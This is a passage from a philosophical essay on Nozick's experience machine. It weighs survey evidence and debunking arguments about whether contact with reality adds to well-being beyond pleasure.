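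If people refuse Nozick's machine because they don't want to lose the real people they love, their refusal still counts against hedonism. A hedonist has to say that a perfect imitation of your sister is as good for you as your sister, and better if it is more fun. Someone who wants the real sister wants more than a certain kind of experience, which is enough for Nozick's argument. Knowing and loving real people is also arguably one of the main ways we are in contact with reality.

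Attachment has the opposite implication when people imagine that they are already in the machine, because the friends they would stay for, as in Weijers's "Trip to Reality", are not real. Weijers similarly says in the 2019 slides that whether the preference is a bias may depend on whether the relationships must continue in reality or only in experience. Smith's defense therefore works better for the people who refuse Nozick's machine than for the 71% who stayed in Smith's.

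Smith also doubted that questionnaires could settle this, because respondents do not feel what they would feel if they really faced the choice. Weijers replied in *We can test the experience machine* (2012). Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, summarizes and agrees with the reply's argument that people are likely to judge more rationally when they are not feeling strong emotion. That is plausible for a fear of electrodes but less so for grief at losing your family, since someone who feels no grief may be overlooking part of what they would lose.

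### When everyone you know has already gone in

Weijers tried to measure the pull of relationships in two surveys presented in 2018. The participants were Americans with at least a high school education, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They imagined being offered, in 2062, a permanent place in a machine built for one person. In this scenario, they had already tried such a machine and found life in it vastly more enjoyable, with none of the usual health problems. The machine would supply enhanced versions of their favorite people. Weijers asked them to say what would be best for themselves, ignoring effects on their families and assuming that the machine always worked.

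Of the 140 people who answered this version, 42% said they should accept. For another 101 people, Weijers added that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own. Whatever the participants chose, they would never have contact with these people again, although the machine would make it seem as if they did. In this group, 68% said they should accept. The 26-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from about 14 to 38, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

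Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of people choosing reality fell from 58% to 32%. But those percentages don't measure how much anyone values reality. If many of the 58% preferred reality only slightly, a modest loss could have changed their minds.

It is also unclear why the extra paragraph had such a large effect. Some people may have wanted reality mainly because their friends were in it. But life without your friends is less pleasant, so a hedonist would also expect more people to enter the machine. Participants may have taken their families' decisions as a sign that the machine was worth entering. They may also have felt less guilty about going in, even though they were asked to leave their families out of the decision.

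The 32% who still chose reality are harder for a hedonist to explain, because they had lost everyone they knew and could have had convincing, even improved, company in the machine. Some of them may have hoped to make new friends outside, in which case they wanted real people more than reality itself.

To separate these motives, Weijers later proposed a case in which every other human being is gone. You can stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates your old relationships, and both lives are equally pleasant. Weijers offers no survey results for this case but expects people to choose the simulated relationships, and infers that Nozick was wrong about the "supreme importance of reality". Even if people would choose this way, the argument against hedonism requires only that reality has some value, not that it outweighs company. Hedonism doesn't explain the predicted choice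 either, because a hedonist should have no preference between two equally pleasant lives.

A shared simulation would be another test. *The Virtual Society* (Rodley, 2025) contrasts Nozick's solitary machine with the "reality machine" in *Reality+*, by the philosopher David Chalmers. Your friends and family can join you in Chalmers's machine, so people who refuse Nozick's because of their relationships should be much less reluctant to enter it. However, Chalmers's users also know that they are in a simulation and can leave when they like. A fair test would have to keep Nozick's conditions and change only whether other people can join.

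Weijers also looked for personal traits that predicted people's answers. In the first survey, each extra point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, lowered the odds of refusing by about 37%, and each step up on a question about feeling depressed in the past week lowered them by about 42%. Both links make sense, since enthusiasts are presumably less put off by the technology and depressed people have more to gain. But Weijers tested many traits, including personality, health, politics and religion, without correcting for the number of tests, which is described in the slides as "fishing". Neither link was statistically significant in the second survey.

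One result is evidence against the idea that attachment keeps people out of the machine, though it is weak evidence because it is as exploratory as the others. When Weijers analyzed the separate questions about well-being together, people who described their relationships as supportive and rewarding were more likely to accept the machine in both surveys, even though their friends would stay outside it in the first.

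### Refusing a different machine

Some people who refuse seem to have answered a different question from the one Nozick asked. Weijers asked the students in the 2012 experiment to explain their choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused Nozick's version showed imaginative resistance, meaning they didn't accept what the thought experiment stipulates. They worried, for example, that the machine would break down or fail to provide the promised bliss. Weijers put another 10% under "overactive imagination" because they added or exaggerated features of the scenario, saying things like "the machine seems scary or unnatural".

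The encyclopedia rightly disputes the second label. One of Nozick's own reasons for refusing was that the machine confines people to a reality made by humans, and a student who calls it unnatural may have that in mind. The word "scary" is a better sign of a distorting influence, but the coding does not separate the two. Popular films may also affect the answers. In *The Matrix*, intelligent machines enslave people and keep them in a simulation, so viewers who remember the film may reject Nozick's machine because they don't want to be exploited. De Brigard's prison version is likely to remind people of the film, since it begins with a tall man in sunglasses called Mr. Smith ringing the doorbell.

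Most students still refused the machine if we exclude those who misread the scenario. Without the 34%, about 77% of the remaining students refused, and without the disputed 10% as well, about 74% did. A hedonist could reply that the excluded students would have entered if they had accepted the scenario as written. If all of the 34% would have done so, which is an extreme assumption, the refusal rate drops from 84% to about 55%. But this corrects only the refusals, and some of the students who chose to enter may also have misread the scenario, perhaps by imagining that they could leave whenever they wanted.

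People are also not very good at knowing why they made a choice. Weijers acknowledges that some students may have invented their reasons afterward, but hopes that these students roughly offset others who could not put their real reasons into words. We have little reason to expect the two groups to balance. Someone with a vague sense that life in a tank would be empty may write that the machine might break, because that is easier to put on a form, and someone who is simply frightened may write that they value reality.

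Changing the scenario is a better test than asking for reasons. When Weijers rewrote Nozick's version to remove such distractions, acceptance roughly doubled from 16%, rising by 16 points according to the 2018 slides. This suggests the distractions accounted for about a fifth of the refusals, although the samples are small enough that the true share could be a third.

### Do philosophers read the case more carefully?

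Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence against the view that training protects philosophers from the biases that affect other people, which philosophers might use to dismiss all this as amateurs' mistakes. The philosophers in the study gave inconsistent answers, and Buscicchi reports that 46% of those who chose reality gave reasons that involved misreading the scenario, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

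Published arguments contain similar mistakes. For example, Bramble doubted that the machine could supply all the pleasures of love because artificial intelligence in 2016 was primitive at language and facial expressions, but those limits have no bearing on an imaginary machine.

The 46% figure may be too high, however. One philosopher in Löhr's study wrote "Gf would be sad", which concerns the girlfriend's feelings, not what is best for the philosopher. Another wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son". This could express a duty to them, but it could also mean that a life without them would be worse for the philosopher. Readers can set aside the effects on their families and still consider how losing their families would affect them. If some of the supposed misreadings were really about the value of relationships, the percentages understate how well both philosophers and laypeople understood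 the question.

Other research casts doubt on whether philosophers are immune to bias. Buscicchi cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who tested philosophers on the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about whether to kill one person to save several. The order and wording of the cases influenced philosophers as much as they influenced other academics. This was true even of philosophers who called themselves experts on the problem. Asking people to take time to reflect did not reduce the effect.

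Buscicchi adds that in a democratic culture the burden of proof should fall on any group that claims special authority. This argument is weak, since we don't think democracy requires doctors to give up their authority about medicine. The experiments make a stronger case, because they tested philosophers on the skill in question and found little advantage. So the large majority of philosophers who refuse the machine in surveys should count for little more than a similar majority of other people. But Löhr's results show that philosophers have much the same trouble with the case as everybody else, which doesn't make anyone's answers more reliable.

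### Would people take a pill instead?

If people are put off by the tank and the electrodes, a less alarming source of pleasure should be more popular. Hindriks and Douven (*Nozick's experience machine*, 2018) tested this by comparing a short version of Nozick's scenario with two pills. The experience pill, taken every day, makes almost all of a person's experiences pleasurable for the rest of their life and does their health no lasting harm. The other pill improves overall functioning.

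| Offer | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Experience machine | 29% |
| Experience pill | 53% |
| Functioning pill | 89% |

People who take the experience pill stay in contact with reality, unlike Nozick's customers. Their friends are still real, and if they write a novel, the novel exists. But as Buscicchi points out, they lose the fit between their feelings and their circumstances. They might feel wonderful at a friend's funeral or just after their own book has failed. The many people who would take the pill are therefore willing to give up appropriate feelings for pleasure, but they may not be willing to give up contact with the world, even if nobody puts them in a tank.

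If people value reality, we would expect more of them to accept the pill, and they do seem readier to take extra pleasure when they can keep their real lives. Hindriks told the BBC in *'Experience machines'* (2024) that the results fit "quite well with Nozick's intuitions". The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people prefer a pill because it is more familiar and less invasive than a tank. The study changed both the type of device and whether people kept their real lives, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point rise comes from each.

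The 47% who refused the experience pill turned down a great deal of pleasure even though they could have kept their friends and their work. A general dislike of pills is unlikely to be the main reason, since 89% would take one that helped them function better. They may have thought that constant pleasure would make them worse at living, or that some events ought to hurt. Whatever put them off the pill could also put people off the machine. In that case, as many as 47 of the 71 percentage points of refusal in this study might have nothing to do with losing contact with reality. Those refusals could still count against hedonism, but they would support the value of appropriate feelings rather than the value of contact with reality.

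Hindriks and Douven also offered a machine that would save people from a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences. Buscicchi reports that 26% accepted, about the same as for the ordinary machine, and concludes that it makes little difference whether the machine provides pleasure or prevents displeasure. This is surprising, because anyone weighing reality against how life feels should be more tempted to escape near-constant misery than to improve an ordinary life. Perhaps the participants did not really imagine the misery, or reacted to the idea of a machine without weighing what it offered.

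It is also hard to reconcile with De Brigard's prison version, in which 21 of 24 students stayed in the machine to avoid a miserable life outside. Reality was grim in both studies, but about 74% of Hindriks and Douven's participants, who started in reality, chose it, compared with only 13% of De Brigard's students, who started in the machine. That gap of about 60 points is larger than the gaps for De Brigard's other versions, and part of it may be status quo bias. But the studies used different participants and scenarios, and a prison is easier to picture than "unpleasant experiences". Choosing reality would also have meant losing everyone they knew for De Brigard's students, whereas Hindriks and Douven's participants could keep their families by choosing it.

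## Do people still prefer reality when both lives feel the same?

People answering Nozick's question have to weigh extra pleasure against everything they would leave behind, so they can refuse for many reasons. Kawall (1999) makes this point in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being* with an offer that involves no machine. You can have an extremely happy and productive life that also makes other people happier, but you must leave your home, family and friends forever. Kawall expects most people to refuse, even though everything in the new life is real. Refusing a happier life therefore doesn't show that someone objects to simulation.

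Some philosophers have responded by asking readers to compare two other people's entire lives, instead of asking whether they would plug in themselves. The two lives feel exactly the same, so neither is more pleasant, but one is lived in the real world and the other in a machine.

### Two lives that feel identical

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of this comparison. The first, from 2006, is by Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism. One person freely chooses a rich and pleasant life, writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. Another has exactly the same experiences inside a machine, and so never writes or discovers anything. Most of us seem to think the real life is better.

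Crisp wanted to remove two distractions. Readers are not asked to give up the life they have, so status quo bias has little effect on their choice. They also have no reason to worry that the machine will break down, because a breakdown would make the two lives feel different.

Eden Lin argued in 2016 that philosophers should use the experience machine to compare two lives that feel the same but differ in their relation to reality. If that is the only difference between the lives, any difference in how good they are must come from it. We only have to judge which life is better for the person living it, not whether we would or should plug in.

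Hedonism implies that two lives that feel the same are equally good. Let *v* be the value that contact with reality adds to a life, measured in units of pleasure, and let *D* be the extra pleasure that the machine provides. The real life is better if *v* is greater than *D*. Hedonists hold that *v* is zero.

- In Nozick's case *D* is large, so a person who thinks the real life is better must believe that reality is worth a great deal of pleasure.
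- When the lives feel identical *D* is zero, so the person only has to believe that reality is worth something.

The comparison therefore requires much less of hedonism's opponents. Someone who would enter Nozick's machine because it offers so much pleasure can still think that Crisp's novelist has the better life. That person is not a hedonist, but a survey using Nozick's question would count their answer as support for hedonism.

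The philosopher Shelly Kagan had used the same kind of comparison in 1994 without a machine. A businessman is happy because his family loves him and his community and colleagues respect him. A second businessman has the same experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for personal gain. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good, which again seems wrong. The second man resembles Nozick's deceived artist, but Kagan compares him with a man who has exactly as much pleasure and is not deceived.

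Crisp's case and Kagan's are more convincing together because they have different weaknesses. A dislike of machines might affect our view of the simulated life in Crisp's case, but Kagan's case involves no machine. Anger at the people who exploit Kagan's businessman might affect our view of how his life went, but nobody need be exploiting the person in Crisp's machine. A hedonist could still propose a separate explanation for each case, though a single explanation of both would be more persuasive.

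Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have proposed that morality distorts the comparison. Crisp's real novelist and scientist contributes to the world and the person in the machine doesn't, so we may admire the real life and mistake our admiration for a judgment about what is good for the person. This suspicion is reasonable for a life full of scientific discoveries, but less convincing for Kagan's businessmen, who could run equally useful companies and pay equally good wages. To test it on Crisp's case, we could imagine that nobody reads the novel and that another scientist publishes the discoveries first. If the real life still seems better for the person, its contribution to the world can't be the whole explanation.

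### Rowland's experiment

To test how people react to equally happy lives, Rowland recruited 81 participants through Mechanical Turk and adapted Weijers's scenario about Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine. Rowland removed the machine's advantage in pleasure, so half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine and half in reality, and his future would be equally long and happy in either.

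Rowland also ruled out several ways of avoiding the question. Boris would die if he refused to choose. Participants imagined that they had tried a machine, had found it "extraordinarily safe" and had felt while inside it that their relationships and achievements were real. As in Weijers's survey, they had to judge only what was best for Boris himself and explain their answer.

Of the 81 participants, 73 (90%) said that Boris should choose the real life. The 95% confidence interval is about 82% to 95%. The eight who chose the machine gave hedonism little support, because seven of them had either ticked the wrong box or believed, contrary to the scenario, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

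However, participants could not say that the two lives were equally good, the answer hedonism requires, so a convinced hedonist had to pick one of two wrong answers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaving out that option was a mistake large enough to severely undermine the study.

Rowland defends the design by noting that only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that the choice made no difference, and that most said reality matters in itself. Rowland also argues that people who thought the lives equally good should have ticked the two boxes about equally often, which would not produce a split of 73 to 8.

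The last point limits how many people could have been indifferent. If all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent, and indifferent people split evenly, then about eight of the 73 who chose reality were indifferent too. That leaves about 65 of the 81, or 80%, who preferred reality. But the assumption of an even split is doubtful. An indifferent person may tick "the real life" because it sounds more respectable, or because some worry about the machine remains. Even a slight lean toward reality could mean that many of the 73 were indifferent.

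The written explanations are better evidence because they bear directly on why people chose reality. But Rowland made people choose before asking for a reason, and had repeatedly told them that Boris would be equally happy either way. Someone who ticked "real life" without much conviction would have had few reasons left to give, and "reality matters" is the obvious one. A "no preference" option would have shown how many people held that view before they had to defend a choice. It's hard to believe that most of the 73 were indifferent, but 90% is probably too high an estimate of the share who value reality for its own sake.

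### Valuing both pleasure and reality

About 55% of Weijers's students chose the machine for Boris when it offered him a much more enjoyable life, but only 10% of Rowland's participants did when it offered no extra enjoyment. The two results are compatible if many people hold Rowland's Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism, the view that reality matters but a large gain in pleasure matters more.

To show that this view is plausible, Rowland describes someone who lives alone in constant pain, achieves nothing and can escape only by entering an experience machine. We can think this person should enter the machine and still think they lose something good by leaving reality. Choosing to enter would not be evidence that they were a hedonist. By the same reasoning, the students who chose the machine for Boris need not have been hedonists.

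In terms of *v* and *D*, Rowland's participants chose reality if they gave *v* any value above zero, while Weijers's students chose it only if they thought *v* was greater than the large gain in pleasure. If the two groups had similar values, their answers divide people roughly as follows:

| Value given to reality | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Some, but less than the extra pleasure in Weijers's machine | 45% |
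| More than the extra pleasure in Weijers's machine | 45% |

These shares are rough because Weijers surveyed students and Rowland online workers, the wording differed in several places, and Rowland's missing third box probably makes the first share too small. But the pattern helps explain why answers change so much when the amount of pleasure changes, a fact that is awkward for both sides. People who thought reality outweighed everything would choose it in both surveys, and convinced hedonists would have no preference in Rowland's.

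Rowland defines the view somewhat loosely, as the claim that pleasure is better than anything else, but such a comparison depends on amounts. Hardly anyone would give up a lifetime of contact with reality for one pleasant afternoon. The results support the more limited claim that many people would accept a simulated life if it were enough of an improvement, though they don't show how much is enough.

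### The freebie problem

The comparison of equally happy lives has another weakness, which would remain even if Rowland had added a third box. Someone who believes that hedonism is almost certainly true can still choose the real life, because they can do so without giving up any pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the freebie problem.

Suppose you are 95% confident in hedonism and the two lives contain 100 units of pleasure each. You give the remaining 5% to a theory on which contact with reality adds another 10 units of value. The expected value of each life is then:

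- machine: 100
- reality: (0.95 × 100) + (0.05 × 110) = 100.5

Reality is the better bet even if you think contact with it probably adds nothing to your well-being. If you are 99.9% confident that it adds nothing, reality still has the higher expected value, at 100.01 compared with 100. The two options would be equal only if you were completely certain, and nobody should be completely certain of a philosophical theory. The calculation could favor the machine if you also thought that contact with reality might be bad in itself, but it is hard to find a theory of well-being that implies this.

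The result changes if choosing reality means giving up some pleasure. If *c* is your confidence in hedonism, reality is the better bet only when (1 − *c*) × *v* is greater than *D*. The table shows how valuable reality would have to be, on the theory you think is probably false, for you to have reason to choose reality.

| Extra pleasure in the machine | Needed value of reality at 50% confidence in hedonism | Needed value of reality at 95% confidence |
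|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything above 0 | Anything above 0 |
| 1 | More than 2 | More than 20 |
| 10 | More than 20 | More than 200 |
| 50 | More than 100 | More than 1,000 |

A person who is 95% sure of hedonism should therefore choose reality when doing so means losing no pleasure, but should refuse to give up 50 units of pleasure for it unless reality might be worth ten times as much as all the pleasure in the original life. Nozick's version is more revealing in one respect, because a person who turns down a large amount of pleasure to stay in reality is unlikely to be hedging against a small chance that hedonism is false.

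When both lives feel the same, choosing reality may be only weak evidence that the chooser values it. Suppose that 95% of people who value reality would choose it if that meant giving up no pleasure, and so would 85% of people who are nearly certain of hedonism. The first group is then only about 1.1 times as likely as the second to choose reality. If choosing reality meant giving up a lot of pleasure, perhaps 60% of the first group and 5% of the second would choose it. The choice would then be much stronger evidence, because the first group would be twelve times as likely to make it.

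The freebie problem is about choices, though, and Lin's question is about which life is better. Someone who is 95% sure of hedonism has a good reason to pick the real life, but should still say that the two lives are probably equally good. The problem is therefore much more serious for Rowland's survey, which asked what Boris should do and offered no way to call the lives equal, than for a reader who considers Crisp's two lives and finds that one seems better.

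The freebie problem also doesn't show that Rowland's participants were hedging. According to Rowland, most of those who chose reality wrote that it matters in itself, not that it might matter and they had nothing to lose by choosing it. People rarely calculate expected values across theories of well-being when they fill out a survey. But they may follow the simpler rule of taking an extra when they give up nothing for it, and Rowland offered them such an extra.

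The encyclopedia concludes that a proper test must make people give up a significant amount of pleasure, since only then can they grasp the value of reality. This asks for too much. Reality needs only some value to refute hedonism, and a person could reasonably think it has a little, but not enough to justify a large sacrifice. The table suggests asking for a small sacrifice instead. That would discourage most people who were only hedging, while people who gave reality a modest value would still accept it.

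At best, comparisons between equally happy lives can show that reality has some weight, but not how much. Someone who would give up one pleasant hour for a real life and someone who would give up half their happiness both say that Crisp's novelist has the better life. Any positive weight is enough for the argument against hedonism, but the amount matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much pleasure to give up for reality, whether in one life or in a whole future.

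### Putting a price on the truth

In *Red or Blue Pill?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2023), the economists Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino and Lukas Bolte registered a plan for an experiment that does attach a price. Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, but this method fails when the question is whether something matters to a person who never learns about it. For example, if a taxpayer will never know whether the government spent her money on a good cause or a bad one, we can't ask her to choose between them without revealing the answer.

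Arrieta and Bolte avoided this difficulty by having participants choose for somebody else, a man called Alex. He would receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Al Roth, containing either handwritten notes to him from the authors or fake ones. Alex strictly preferred the genuine notes, but once he had the books, neither he nor anyone else could tell which kind he had. He was also due a surprise bonus, which participants could reduce to make sure he got the genuine notes.

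Each participant answered twelve questions. One asked whether Alex should get the genuine or the fake notes when neither came with extra money, a free offer like Rowland's. Others added between $1 and $50 to the fake notes, so choosing the genuine ones cost Alex money. Participants answered both for a case in which Alex would learn which notes he had and for one in which he would not. Arrieta and Bolte planned to recruit 1,500 people and to vary how likely Alex thought it was that his notes were genuine.

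The case in which Alex never finds out is a small version of the comparison between identical lives. A hedonist should accept even $1 on his behalf, since he can enjoy spending a dollar and can't enjoy a difference he never notices. Someone who turns down the dollar seems to think having the genuine notes is good for Alex anyway. The amount they would turn down also measures how good they think it is, which Rowland's survey could not measure.

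Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, the abstract of a talk, reports how the participants divided:

| View of well-being | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Independent of what the person believes | 42% |
| Determined only by what the person believes | 22% |
| Dependent on both beliefs and reality | 29% |

The figures very probably come from this experiment. The abstract describes the same method of choosing for others, and Bolte lists a joint paper with Arrieta under the same main title, although the abstract does not mention Alex's books. The three groups add up to 93%, and the abstract does not classify the remaining 7%.

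In total, 71% of participants thought that something besides a person's beliefs affects how well things go for that person, more than three times the 22% who thought that only beliefs matter. This majority is smaller than Rowland's 90%, as one would expect if some of Rowland's participants chose reality only because they gave up nothing by doing so. But the two studies asked such different questions that we can't use the gap to estimate how many participants chose reality for this reason.

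The largest group, 42% of participants, apparently treated Alex's beliefs as irrelevant. This is puzzling because he will presumably be disappointed if he learns that his notes are fake, and most theories of well-being treat disappointment as bad for him. Some participants may hold a strict desire theory, on which Alex is better off if he gets what he wants, whether or not he knows it. Others may not have been thinking about his well-being at all. They may have felt that they should respect his wish for the genuine notes, or that letting him treasure a fake would be dishonest. Even hedonists about what is good for Alex can have such moral reasons for paying. The participants who cared about both beliefs and reality are closer to Rowland's picture of people who value both, but they made up only 29% of the total.

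Arrieta and Bolte also assumed that people choose for others as they would for themselves. In Weijers's surveys, students were more willing to choose the machine for a stranger than for themselves, which gives some reason to doubt this. If the same is true of handwritten notes, participants might care more about having genuine ones themselves than about Alex having them.

The plan included three further questions without money at stake, to see whether people who paid for genuine notes gave similar answers elsewhere. One was a short version of Nozick's. Another was about an art collective that bought an Andy Warhol drawing worth $20,000, made 999 indistinguishable copies, mixed them with the original and sold each for $250. Is the buyer who unknowingly got the original better off? In the last question, the government raises a man's taxes by $100 to help flooded families. He would gladly have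 paid if he had known about the flood, but he never hears of it and dislikes paying taxes. The Warhol buyer would have the same experiences with a copy, whereas the tax that satisfies the taxpayer's wish makes his experiences slightly worse. Anyone who says the taxpayer is better off is therefore giving the satisfaction of his wish more weight than his annoyance.

The books experiment also makes it hard to separate the value of reality from the value of getting what one wants, because Alex wanted the genuine notes. Adding a recipient who did not care whether the notes were real would help. If participants still gave up part of that person's bonus, they would be treating genuineness as good for people regardless of what they want. If participants did not, their answers would support a desire theory instead. Either result would count against hedonism, provided participants were judging what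 was good for the recipient.

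## Can hedonists explain the intuition away?

Many people judge that a real life is better for the person living it than a simulated one that feels the same. A hedonist can accept that people make this judgment and argue that it comes from something other than the value of reality.

### What the explanation has to do

A debunking explanation has to meet three conditions:

1. It identifies something that really causes the intuition.
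2. It shows that this cause would produce the intuition even if hedonism were true.
3. It leaves the evidence for hedonism standing.

Suppose you feel sure that a friend dislikes you, and then learn that someone slipped you a drug that causes paranoia. The drug would have made you suspicious however your friend felt, so your suspicion is no longer evidence. But if the drug also scrambles your memories of your friend's kindness, you can't use them to conclude that your friend likes you, so you don't know either way.

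The cause also has to be strong enough. Suppose again that a large majority against the machine would be 80% likely if contact with reality is good in itself and 20% likely if hedonism is true. Let *q* be the chance that some other cause would produce the same majority by itself, whichever view is right. The majority then favors the value of reality by the ratio

(*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*)) ÷ (*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)).

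| Chance that the other cause is enough by itself | Ratio in favor of reality |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 |
| 25% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.07 |

If a proposed cause has an even chance of being enough to explain the intuition, the intuition loses much of its force as evidence against hedonism, but not all of it. A hedonist needs to be nearly certain of the explanation to conclude that the intuition provides almost no evidence.

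Hedonists could also decline to explain the intuition away. Jonathan Ichikawa argues that philosophers are obliged to explain intuitions away less often than people suppose. A hedonist might accept that the intuition is some evidence against hedonism but say that better evidence outweighs it. They would then need to produce that evidence, much of which consists of other intuitions.

### Learning to want reality

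*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) offers the most ambitious debunking explanation. It begins with a theory of how people acquire desires, taken from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. A desire grows stronger when acting on it makes us happy and fades when acting on it makes us unhappy. In time, we come to want things for their own sake that we first wanted because they made us happy. For example, someone who takes up philosophy because they enjoy it may carry on for a while after the enjoyment has gone.

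Silverstein thinks we learned to want reality because deception nearly always ends in suffering. Eventually we want the truth even when a deception would never hurt us. The experience machine is a deception of this harmless kind, but we still refuse it because our desires developed in a world without such machines.

Silverstein combines this with the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's "paradox" that people who care too much about pleasure tend to miss it. Scholars enjoy study most when curiosity makes them forget themselves, and artists enjoy their work most when they are absorbed in it. If Sidgwick is right, pursuing pleasure directly repeatedly disappoints people, so their desire for pleasure weakens while their desires for things like friendship and autonomy grow. The machine avoids the paradox because its users forget they entered it and believe they are writing novels and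 making friends. But people who have learned to distrust the direct pursuit of pleasure may recoil from the machine anyway.

Silverstein supports the paradox mostly by observing that the happiest people tend to pursue many different goods. Happiness could instead be the cause, since happy people may have more energy for other pursuits. But the explanation clearly meets one of the conditions, because if pleasure and pain trained us to want the truth, they would have done so even if hedonism were true.

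The harder question is whether our desires did develop as Silverstein describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein relies on psychological hedonism, the view that only pleasure motivates people, and that refusing the machine is a counterexample. Lemos (2004) also replies to Silverstein and defends the machine as an argument against psychological hedonism. This objection partly fails because Silverstein agrees that people want things other than pleasure for their own sake, and tries to explain how they came to want them. Someone with the history Silverstein describes would refuse the machine.

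Brain research raises a more serious problem. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues have found that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems. They measure liking in rats by watching the rats' faces, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions stop seeking food and starve unless fed, but they still lick their lips at sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food without showing more signs of liking it.

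In a 2013 experiment, Berridge and the psychologist Mike Robinson taught rats that a lever signaled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it. They had never enjoyed the salty water, so past pleasure could not have taught them to want it.

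This is a counterexample to the claim that every desire comes from past pleasure. Silverstein says in a footnote that pleasure need only be a large part of the story, and a craving for salt is very different from a wish to live in the real world. But once we know that some desires have other origins, we need evidence that the wish for reality began with pleasure. Silverstein offers a plausible story but no direct evidence.

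The gap between wanting and liking also supports part of Silverstein's argument. Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them for their own sake. In this world, nobody enjoys smoking, yet people refuse a cure that would free them to pursue happiness. It would be absurd to conclude that smoking is the only thing good for them, so even a nearly universal desire can be a poor guide to what is good for people. Silverstein calls this world "quite unlike our own", but severe addiction seems to come close to it.

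This reply works well against the argument that reality must be good for us because we want it. It works less well against people who compare two lives and judge that one is better, because a judgment about what is good for someone need not follow from a desire. Smokers, for example, can crave a cigarette while knowing it will do them no good.

Silverstein also claims, more boldly, that hedonism best explains why all our desires can be traced to happiness. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, replies that if we had our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, this wouldn't make the judgment that reproducing is good any more reliable than our other judgments about value. Similarly, a child learns to avoid hot stoves because burns hurt, but that doesn't show that the pain is the only bad thing about losing a hand.

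### When it is useful to value more than pleasure

Hewitt (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, raises doubts that don't depend on a complete theory of desire. One is that people often can't ignore practical worries just because a philosopher tells them to. Hewitt suggests describing in concrete detail the circumstances that would make those worries irrelevant, and thinks our feelings about the machine may then become less negative. This fits Weijers's finding that more people accepted the machine when Nozick's scenario was rewritten to reduce distractions.

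The distress of plugging in may be one of these worries. Nozick asked what a few moments of distress would matter compared with a lifetime of bliss. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people avoid the dentist even when going would be good for them. Someone who cares only about pleasure could refuse the machine for the same reason. This could explain some refusals, but probably not the judgment that one stranger's life went better than another's, since no one has to plug in to make that comparison.

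Hewitt also argues that our judgments about the machine are "pre-reflective", meaning that we make them before working out our reasons. Thinking harder afterward may not reveal where they came from. A person who dislikes a house on sight may blame the wallpaper when they were reacting to a faint smell of damp. Similarly, someone may sincerely say that they reject the machine because they value reality when something else produced their reaction. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't identify the cause. The same argument could also apply to the judgment that pleasure is good.

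Hewitt also argues that, in the actual world, we may get the most pleasure by treating some other things as ends in themselves. Someone who sees friends only as sources of pleasure will probably have worse friendships and enjoy them less. Hedonism may therefore justify treating friendship as valuable in itself, and people who do so will dislike the machine. So we should expect intuitions that seem anti-hedonistic even if hedonism is true.

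People might be unable to set a useful attitude aside even when they are only considering a thought experiment, just as some false impressions persist after we understand them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them. The value of reality might be a similar illusion. But we can check the lines with a ruler, and it's hard to say what we could use to check our judgments about well-being.

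Roger Crisp proposes that we evolved to value more than pleasure because doing so was useful. As Bramble reports, Crisp suggests early humans who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive, and so understood the world better. Those who cared about accomplishment for its own sake may have been better hunters, and their companions rewarded them with food and status. Natural selection would favor these attitudes if they helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not honesty and accomplishment are good for us in themselves.

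The story is plausible, but plausible stories about the Stone Age are easy to invent. Bramble also asks how wanting something makes it seem good for people in general. A man who wants to be a great hunter doesn't need to believe that hunting well is good for everyone else. Perhaps the wider belief comes from raising children and praising neighbors, but that is a further guess. Bramble himself finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for a person, but he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake or values accomplishment in the way Crisp describes. A hedonist could answer that Bramble may be wrong about his own desires, or may have picked up the intuition from other people.

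### Mistaking one kind of value for another

De Lazari-Radek and Singer blame misplaced moral admiration for our intuitions about the machine. Rowland lists them among the philosophers who think that irrelevant factors distort these intuitions. Their explanation is probably the most familiar from ordinary life. At a funeral, we say that someone "had a good life" when we partly mean that they were good. This confusion could occur even if hedonism were true, and it gives us no reason to distrust the belief that pleasure is good.

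Silverstein thinks Nozick removed moral concerns by letting everyone else plug in too. This removes the duty to stay outside, but perhaps not our admiration for what people achieve there. We can admire a scientist who cured a disease without thinking that anyone now has a duty to do the same.

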